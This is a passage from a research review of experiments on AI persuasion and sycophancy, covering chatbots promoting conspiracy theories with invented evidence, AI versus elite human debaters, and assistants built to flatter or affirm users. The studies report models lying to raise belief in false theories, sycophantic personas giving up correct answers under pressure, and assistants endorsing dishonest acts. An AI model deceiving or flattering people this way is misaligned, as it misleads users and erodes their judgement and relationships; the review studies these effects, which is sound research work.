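These results may mean that people respond to reasons. Belief fell when the AI gave reasons and hardly changed when it didn't. Deference to AI can't explain much of this, since Boissin and colleagues found that people who thought they were talking to an expert changed their beliefs just as much. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that people with more trust in AI shifted more, but those with low trust still shifted by about 10.7 points. People who said they were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also shifted more, as we would expect if evidence is what persuades people.

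The competing explanation is that people respond to whatever looks like a reason. A message that names an institute, a temperature and a date sounds well informed, and few people will stop mid-conversation to look up the temperature at which steel weakens. Citing sources was associated with persuasion about as strongly as rebutting the evidence was, with no significant difference between the two. This result fits both explanations equally well.

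When an AI uses good evidence to correct a false belief, it should succeed whether people are persuaded by good evidence or by anything that looks like it. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers have to test the AI arguing for something false.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI that was allowed to lie then argued for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, the AI had as much room to raise their belief as to lower it. Nearly all the theories were false, and the researchers corrected the AI's false claims afterwards.

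In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, and it almost never refused to argue for the theory.

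Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against it (3.84), although 26.5% of the claims for it were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against it. They found the AI more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and said they learned more that was new to them. The higher ratings may reflect a mild belief-consistency effect, because people had picked theories they found partly credible, and an AI that argued against those theories was also disputing their judgement.

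These results are strong evidence against the idea that listeners can sense falsehood, but they don't show that listeners ignore reasons. Suppose a chatbot reports that output rose in 50 of the 60 firms that tried a four-day week. If the trial exists, that is a good reason to think firms can maintain output on a shorter week, and a listener who finds the report plausible should become more confident that they can. The listener has considered how well the evidence supports the conclusion, but has had to take the evidence itself on trust. This probably best describes most of these conversations. If so, evidence should persuade, stories should persuade less, and invented evidence should work nearly as well as real evidence.

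None of these experiments kept the facts the same while making the reasoning worse, so they don't show how sensitive people are to whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

### Requiring the AI to tell the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theories, but arguing for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This advantage for the truth came from the AI rather than its listeners, because the AI had more accurate evidence to draw on when debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the AI failed to do so, often arguing against the theory once it began to lay out the facts.

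When the truthful AI did promote the theory, it was about 64% as persuasive as the ordinary version. It could mislead by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the first two experiments, belief also rose by more than 10 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking each sentence would therefore not protect a listener from being misled by the overall argument.

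A fourth experiment used models from four companies, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each had permission to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When instructed to support the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in most conversations, which is why belief fell. Among the other three models, the one that lied least was the most persuasive. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

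The experiments also found two advantages for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell to nearly 6 points below its starting level. The correction came with an admission that the first AI had misled people, which gave them a reason to distrust the earlier argument as well as facts against it.

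### AI against human persuaders

Reviews from 2025 suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the spread of individual scores, so that studies with different scales could be compared. The overall figure was 0.02, which is negligible and not statistically significant.

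That average covers earlier models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of the twelve comparisons used single written messages instead of conversations. Two measured perceived quality, meaning how effective people thought a message was, rather than belief change. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so some of the AI persuaders probably did better than people and others worse.

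In one of the seven studies, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people debated an issue with a human or with GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. The odds of ending up in greater agreement with the opponent were 81.7% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information than when it was a human without it. The press often misreports this as proof that AI is "82% more persuasive" than humans. Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the difference. If a person had an even chance of reaching some level of agreement after debating a human, they would have about a 65% chance after debating this version of GPT-4.

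Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than a human's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The headline figure also has a wide margin of error, from 26% to 161%. In the much larger political experiments of 2025, personal information added less than one point, however researchers supplied it. GPT-4's apparent benefit from it was therefore probably overestimated or specific to that setting.

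Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made the strongest comparison. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners didn't know whether their partner was human or AI. The table gives the effect of each group of persuaders relative to a control chat, and the AI's lead over each group.

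| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers coached 43 debaters for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by only a point, which could be chance. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

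The researchers think the number of claims explains most of the AI's lead. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and after they adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no significant difference. But the coached debaters tied with an AI that made more than twice as many claims as they did. The researchers' figures imply that the debaters made fewer than five per conversation. Perhaps the debaters chose their points better, or people do something else well that a count of claims doesn't measure.

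### How people rated their partners

Limiting the AI also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, each by nearly 12 points out of 100. Enjoyment and the sense of being understood fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human. So people notice when a partner gives them less information, and they rate its arguments lower. Perceived quality and belief change both fell here, as they did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, where partisan warnings made people rate ChatGPT as less persuasive and also reduced its effect.

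In another experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger than the canvassers' and said that it taught them more. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been persuaded. For example, someone who has just agreed to donate may remember the whole conversation more favourably.

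None of these ratings tracked accuracy. Inaccurate claims went with the feeling of having learned a lot just as strongly as accurate ones did.

### How long the effects last

In the political experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the debater experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 at the follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

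According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, opinions formed without much thought should fade faster. The AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, yet its effect faded no faster than the humans' did. This is modest evidence that people weren't merely overwhelmed. But opinions that moved by 13 points lost most of that change within a year, so the new opinions weren't very firmly held.

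### One message or a whole conversation

If people respond mainly to evidence, conversation in itself shouldn't matter much. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways for an AI to argue against people's views on immigration and schools: a general message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn debate, and questions meant to help people persuade themselves. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nearly 3,700 people took part and that their views moved by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the general message, and the self-persuasion approach was often the weakest.

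*Just the Facts* found a similar result with 903 people and GPT-5.2. A full conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 14.6 points, and a single message lowered it by 11.8. After adjusting for the control group, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

But the 2025 political experiments found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also lists studies on both sides.

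Much of the disagreement between studies may come from how much evidence people saw and how well it fit their own reasons. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were the same in all four approaches, so their conversations could add little. The single message in *Just the Facts* already answered the participant's own reasons, which is much of what a conversation does. A 200-word message to a stranger, by contrast, leaves out much of what an AI can say in seven turns. On this account, a chatbot is more persuasive than a leaflet about the four-day week mainly because it addresses the reader's actual worry, and a leaflet that addressed the same worry would do nearly as well.

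### Changing minds and prompting action

Most of this research measures only people's stated opinions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured behavior in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. After talking to an AI, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website, for causes including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, by giving their name and email address. Compared with a control chat, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

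The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few conditions. A simple calculation puts the true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.55 in the first experiment, and between about −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. All eight strategies in the second experiment also worked fairly well on signatures, so there was little variation in signatures for the effects on attitudes to predict.

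The results for information are more convincing. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes in the second experiment, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Letting the AI combine all the strategies, including helping people plan how they would act, raised it by 23.7. How much people felt they had learned closely followed the effect on attitudes but not the effect on signing. Facts did help with action in the Save the Children experiment, where the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence out of a pound and the canvassers by 6.6. But those facts were about what a donation would achieve, not how serious the problem was.

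The effects on belief and action also differed in the conspiracy experiments. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with any of the models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately find plausible. Still, people whose belief moved further tended to change their posts more, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.41 in the two groups.

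In the petition experiments, the chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did. A chatbot could therefore get a supporter of the four-day week to sign a petition without changing their opinion, and an experiment that measured only opinions would not detect that effect.

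## Experiments with agreeing and disagreeing assistants

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and it often sides with a user who describes a quarrel or states an opinion. To study how this affects people, researchers randomly assign them to an assistant built to agree or one built not to. They then compare what people say about the assistant with what those people later think or do.

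People usually like the agreeing assistant better. Most of these experiments weren't designed to test the much stronger claim that people prefer agreement to truth.

### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often assistants affirm what users do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, 11,587 messages about things people had done or were thinking of doing. They then used an AI judge to measure the share of replies that affirmed the action, leaving out unclear replies.

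| Messages | People affirmed | Models affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | no figure | 47% |

In one of the dishonest acts, the user planned to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some paperwork.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. This seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it means 49 percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from a baseline of zero. The figure also excludes the many replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements.

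The Reddit figure is the weakest evidence of the three. On the forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether they behaved badly. The human affirmation rate is zero only because the researchers picked posts where the vote had gone against the writer, and a model answering yes or no at random would have affirmed half of them. But random answers can't explain the 87% rate on the advice requests, so the tendency to side with users looks real.

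Reddit voters also hear only one side of each dispute, and they may have unusual standards. Cheng and colleagues found similar results using online workers' judgements, which eases the worry about Reddit. But a majority view still doesn't settle what is right or wrong. Someone who thinks it is fine to skip a cousin's wedding isn't mistaken just because most voters disagree.

### What happens when an assistant says you were right

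Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas where Reddit users had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The agreeing model affirmed people about as often as commercial assistants do.

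The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the assistant agreed.

| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

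The effects were much smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about it. Judging from the percentages, willingness to make amends in the live chat averaged about 4.9 after criticism and 4.4 after agreement. Both averages are above the midpoint, so agreement made people less willing to apologise but didn't turn most of them against it. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote, 75% of those who had talked to a critical assistant apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to an agreeing one.

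Participants rated the agreeing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeing assistant 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Agreement changed people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the assistant.

The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An argument that you treated your flatmate fairly is weaker if it never considers what the flatmate might say, so on average people rated arguments higher when they left more out. This is some of the better evidence that the perceived quality of an argument can differ from its actual quality. The omission also means that the experiments changed two things at once. People may have felt more justified because the assistant agreed with them or because nothing reminded them of the flatmate.

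### The human label and perceived objectivity

In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. The human label raised perceived quality by about 0.64 points, compared with 0.90 for agreement. It had a larger effect than agreement on moral trust, which is belief in the adviser's integrity (1.09 points compared with 0.68).

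People gave better ratings to an assistant labelled as human, but the label had no significant effect on how far they thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. Landes and colleagues found the same pattern with moral advice. A null result can't prove that the influence was identical, but it suggests that distrusting machines does little to protect people from a flattering one.

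Whether participants saw the adviser as objective mattered more. Agreement had a larger effect on both outcomes among those who did, and many participants described an agreeing model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This makes sense because people who think they behaved well will see a reply that says so as a plain account of the facts. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports a similar pattern in political conversations.

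However, Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity without randomly assigning it, so some people may have called the adviser objective because it had already convinced them. The finding by Ballot and colleagues on perceived neutrality has the same problem.

### Agreement compared with what?

All three experiments compare an assistant that approves with one that disapproves, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from each. In the live chat, people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after talking to the agreeing assistant, and about 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If they would have given 4.7 without talking to anyone, agreement raised the rating and criticism lowered it by about the same amount. If they would have given 5.2 anyway, the whole difference came from criticism. Agreeing assistants would then not be making people more self-righteous,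 but they would still be missing an opportunity to talk them out of it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They left out a neutral assistant because people often took its replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes the missing comparison with a neutral assistant, which was given no instructions about what position to take. Because models tend to agree anyway, the researchers also used a second AI step to remove any remaining validating language from its replies. Over three weeks, people who talked to the agreeing assistant felt more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging one, but not significantly more than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more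 than a neutral conversation did, or make them worse at seeing the other side.

These results partly favour the second story, but they don't settle the question. If people hear neutrality as approval, the neutral assistant may have raised their certainty too. In another of the paper's experiments, with 391 people, the agreeing assistant did score higher than the neutral one for giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next. It would help to measure how right people felt before the conversation, and to include a group that talked about something else, as the persuasion experiments did.

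The preference for the agreeing assistant is much better supported. People felt more understood by it than by the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful and felt better afterwards. So avoiding criticism isn't the only reason people prefer agreeing assistants. Yet the 391 participants rated the two assistants about equally on practical advice and new perspectives. They valued the agreeing one mostly for emotional support and recognition of their strengths.

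### The gap between accuracy and approval

Quarrels rarely have a checkable answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, wanted to compare how well an assistant sticks to the truth with how much people like it. They made four versions, or personas, of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions:

- The objective persona judges claims on their merits and changes its mind only for a good reason.
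- The default persona gets no special instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona leads with agreement and raises any doubts gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona never tells users they are wrong, even when they are.

The researchers first ran all four through published tests.

| Persona | Accepts the user's framing | Sides with both parties to a quarrel | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure |
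|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3% | 19.4% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 50.5% | 24.6% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 58.8% | 40.7% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 71.6% | 62.7% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The quarrel test gives a model the same story from each side and checks whether it clears both tellers of blame. Nobody has to decide who was at fault, so the test avoids the problem with crowd verdicts. Sometimes neither party is to blame, and random verdicts would clear both a quarter of the time, but the two sycophantic personas cleared both well over a quarter of the time.

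The last two columns come from different sets of questions, so the personas can be compared within each column but not across the two. The personas were almost equally accurate on ordinary exam questions, so the instructions hadn't changed the model's knowledge. The pressure test uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the model answers, a simulated user keeps arguing for a wrong answer.

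"Accuracy" in this test therefore means not giving in to a user who is wrong. A model that never changed its answer would score very well, and the objective persona was instructed to hold its position. The test can't show whether it would also give in when the user was right. Still, a user who wrongly insists that output rose by 40% in a trial of the four-day week is better off with an assistant that keeps disagreeing.

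The kind of pressure strongly affected how often the model changed its answer. When a user only asked whether the model was sure, even the hard-sycophantic persona swapped a right answer for a wrong one just 15.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the objective persona.

The default was already very agreeable. On one set of opinion questions with two possible answers, it matched the user's view 71.7% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user would match it about half the time. In another test, the model gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user said they really liked the piece, the default's feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The same was true of the objective persona in 65.2% of such comparisons.

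Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans each talk with one of the personas about three policies, including whether a four-day week should become the standard. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective persona about 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than each of the others on respect and satisfaction. They also trusted it about 0.5 points less than the default.

The objective persona's average scores were still on the favourable side of the scale, at 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The default scored higher on satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26). Users seem to have found the objective persona acceptable but less pleasant.

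Part of this reaction may have been to the objective persona's tone. It had instructions to be respectful, but also to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws without being asked, while both sycophantic personas had instructions to be warm. The respect score measured whether the assistant had treated the user's viewpoint respectfully, so a curt reply could lower it even if the assistant agreed completely. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it.

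Cheng and colleagues varied tone by making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. This didn't change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and the only rating of the adviser it affected was moral trust. That is some reason to think tone doesn't fully explain the effects of agreement, although an assistant can sound friendly without disagreeing gently.

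Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, and both had slightly lower estimated satisfaction. If users wanted as much agreement as possible, the hard-sycophantic persona should have scored highest. Naveed and Fain could have missed a small advantage, because they had only about 50 people per persona and ratings near the top of the scale had little room to rise. But the simplest reading is that the default already agrees as much as most users want.

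### Opinions and emails hardly differed

Despite the difference in approval, people were about equally likely to change their opinion whichever persona they talked to. The table gives the share of discussions with each outcome and the average improvement in a separate writing task scored from 0 to 5.

| Persona | Opinion changed | Opinion grew stronger | Confidence fell | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
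| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The first column counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't distinguish someone who went from "agree" to "strongly agree" about the four-day week from someone who went from "agree" to "neither". With the default, three quarters of the changes were towards a stronger opinion, compared with only about half with the objective persona.

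Naveed and Fain did find a difference in direction, with the objective persona moving people about 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the policy compared with the default. That would make sense if most participants began in favour and the objective persona questioned their reasons. None of the three policy questions has a correct answer, so the shift doesn't mean that anyone ended up closer to the truth.

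The evidence on confidence is weaker. Confidence clearly fell more often with the objective persona than with the default, but the overall difference between the four personas narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The hard-sycophantic persona also lowered confidence more often than the default, which is hard to explain if flattery makes people sure of themselves.

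In the writing task, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about being sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from one of the personas, revised their drafts and submitted them to an AI grader. The emails improved a little whichever persona gave the feedback. Adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the final scores differed between personas by less than 0.05 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way.

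People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one. The extra words didn't make the emails measurably better.

This null result gives only limited reassurance about sycophancy. The emails were easy to write, and nearly two thirds of participants described their English as advanced. All four personas also had the same instructions to comment on matters such as clarity, grammar and missing details. If an assistant called a complaint about headphones wonderful but mentioned that it didn't ask for a refund date, the participant would still add the date. Flattery should do more harm when the assistant's main job is to say that a plan or an argument doesn't work.

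### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

An experiment by Hall and Hart suggests that people might gain something from an assistant they like less. According to Lee's Korean-language account of the study, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them. They discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its usual settings.

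People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more, liked the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one said they had learned more, and they also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which fits what Naveed and Fain found about the default.

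Feeling that you have learned something is weak evidence that you have, as the false claims in the debater experiments showed. The longer and deeper replies are better evidence, because they show more of what Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration. But people also write more when defending themselves, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did after the strongest partisan warning. Lee says that Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision about their relationship.

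The experiment suggests that people can see some value in disagreement. Participants who talked to the challenging chatbot credited it with teaching them something, even though they were less keen to come back.

### Do users prefer agreement to truth?

Users can prefer agreement to truth only if they can tell when an assistant is agreeing with something false, and in these experiments they mostly couldn't. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy with a simulated user and questions about misconceptions, but measured approval with real people discussing matters of opinion, so no participant saw the default assistant abandon a right answer and still rated it highly. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their results don't show people knowingly preferring incorrect answers.

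Users may not notice when an assistant makes mistakes. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on problem-solving with sycophantic assistants, couldn't tell whether the chatbot had given wrong information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the answers made people more sceptical, which suggests that they care about more than agreement or charm.

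Someone who cares only about truth may also prefer an assistant that agrees with them, since the Bayesian models showed that agreement can be a reasonable sign of accuracy to a user who doesn't suspect flattery. That would explain why Cheng and colleagues' participants praised agreeing models for their honesty, which they would be unlikely to do if they had chosen comfort over honesty.

Cheng and colleagues' finding on quality is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. Participants in the imagined dilemmas had read the whole story, so they could have noticed that a reply ignored the other person without looking anything up. On average, they still rated the agreeing replies higher. But they had just imagined being the person whose behaviour was in question, and may not have been looking for what the reply left out.

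*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled assistants, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeing assistant was chosen by 54.6%, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

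People who picked the agreeing assistant tended to say that it understood them best, and they called their choice easy to talk to more often than people who picked the challenging one did. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

A narrow majority chose agreement, largely for company. This seems to reflect a difference in what people want from a conversation, and perhaps a willingness to give up some objectivity for it. The result doesn't show what they would choose on a question of fact. Someone who wants sympathy after a breakup may still want the truth about a drug interaction. Participants were also choosing whom they wanted to talk to, and they might have chosen differently if asked whose advice they would rely on when something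 was at stake.

People may act on advice from an assistant they chose for its sympathy. The three-week study randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Each person with an assistant had 12 conversations about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeing assistant reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people with the neutral or challenging one. Its advice was also less considerate of others and more focused on the user.

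The same study lasted three weeks, while nearly all of this research covers a single session. That matters because new users might enjoy praise at first, then tire of it or learn that it means nothing. Over the three weeks, people kept finding the agreeing assistant more helpful than the others, and their sense that it understood them grew, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

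By the end, these people had become nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the assistant as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. Three weeks is long enough for the novelty to wear off, but it may be too short for someone to realize that ending a friendship was a mistake, and until they do, they have little reason to rate the assistant lower.

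## Experiments that separate tone from content

An assistant that sides with a user usually praises them, speaks warmly, and gives reasons for their position while leaving out the reasons against it. If people's beliefs change because of the praise, developers could make assistants safer by making them less gushing. But if the choice of reasons matters more, an assistant could mislead people without complimenting them at all. To find out, researchers have to change one of these things and keep the others the same.

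### Validation and one-sided facts

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked briefly with a chatbot about a divisive political issue. According to PsyPost, the first experiment had 1,083 Americans discuss gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

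Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small compared with the roughly ten points that chatbots often produce when they argue for a policy, perhaps because people who already hold a strong view have little room to become more extreme. GPT-4o without instructions didn't significantly increase extremity.

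People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and tended to choose it when they could. They also saw it as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. After talking to the validating chatbot, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

A second experiment extended the work to abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the validating and questioning chatbots gave facts about the issue, and the others only affirmed or disagreed. The validating chatbots left people with more extreme views than the questioning ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on validation.

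So being told "you're right" without reasons made a conversation pleasant but didn't noticeably harden people's views. Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle hinted at the same thing, since the chatbot's choice of examples seemed to do more harm than its praise. But like Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this comparison is between agreement and disagreement, and it could have missed a small effect of validation. In the first experiment, the whole gap in extremity between the two chatbots was only about five points.

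According to the abstract of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), quoted by Human Progress, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The chatbot flattered them and mostly offered considerations that supported their first leaning. On average, its advice still moved their choices away from that leaning, which most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected.

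One possible explanation is that people have usually already thought of the reasons for their own side. Suppose a supporter of the four-day week knows five reasons for it and none against. If a chatbot lists four of those five and adds two objections, its answer favors the user's side, but only the objections are new to the user. A chatbot strictly instructed to validate the user, like the one Rathje and colleagues built, would presumably have left the objections out.

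### Spoken conversations about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied an assistant that could flatter people while arguing against them. They asked 616 British adults to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most participants then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One group's assistant was instructed to maintain that feminism hasn't gone far enough, another's that it has gone too far, and a third's had no assigned stance. The researchers never told the assistant to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

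A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the 452 transcripts for six rhetorical techniques:

- **Validation:** praising the user's insight in enthusiastic terms.
- **Evidence:** bringing in facts or examples that the user hadn't mentioned.
- **Questions:** asking something that takes a premise for granted.
- **Hedging:** making a point in cautious or humble language.
- **Pivoting:** evading an argument by moving to a related topic.
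- **Reframing:** changing the meaning or the supposed cause of what the user said.

Its coding matched a human's about 92% of the time on 19 test transcripts. In the table, a negative shift means a move towards "not far enough", compared with the control group.

| | Argued "not far enough" | No assigned stance | Argued "too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Conversations with new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
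| Addressed the user's own reasons | 84.8% | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| Sycophantic conversations | 87.4% | 98.2% | 86.9% |

Users' opinions moved towards whichever position the assistant took, but much further in one direction than the other. The assistant used validation and reframing in nearly every conversation, whatever its stance. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it was also more evasive, hedging in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups, and pivoting in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%. If the user disagreed with that position, it addressed their reasons only 24.5% of the time.

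Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's training inclined it towards "not far enough", the position it also moved people towards when it had no assigned stance. They add that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for the other position. People moved more when the assistant gave more evidence and answered their reasons, but the researchers didn't assign these features, so they can't show that the features caused the movement.

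A conversation counted as sycophantic if the assistant reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, which included disagreeing so softly that the user's position went uncontested. Sycophancy measured this way had no detectable association with opinion change. But users in sycophantic conversations felt more strongly that the assistant shared their views (2.65 points higher), had more positive feelings (1.90) and rated it as more persuasive (1.70). The link between sycophancy and this sense of shared views was strongest when the assistant was arguing for a position, perhaps because the flattery made up for the disagreement.

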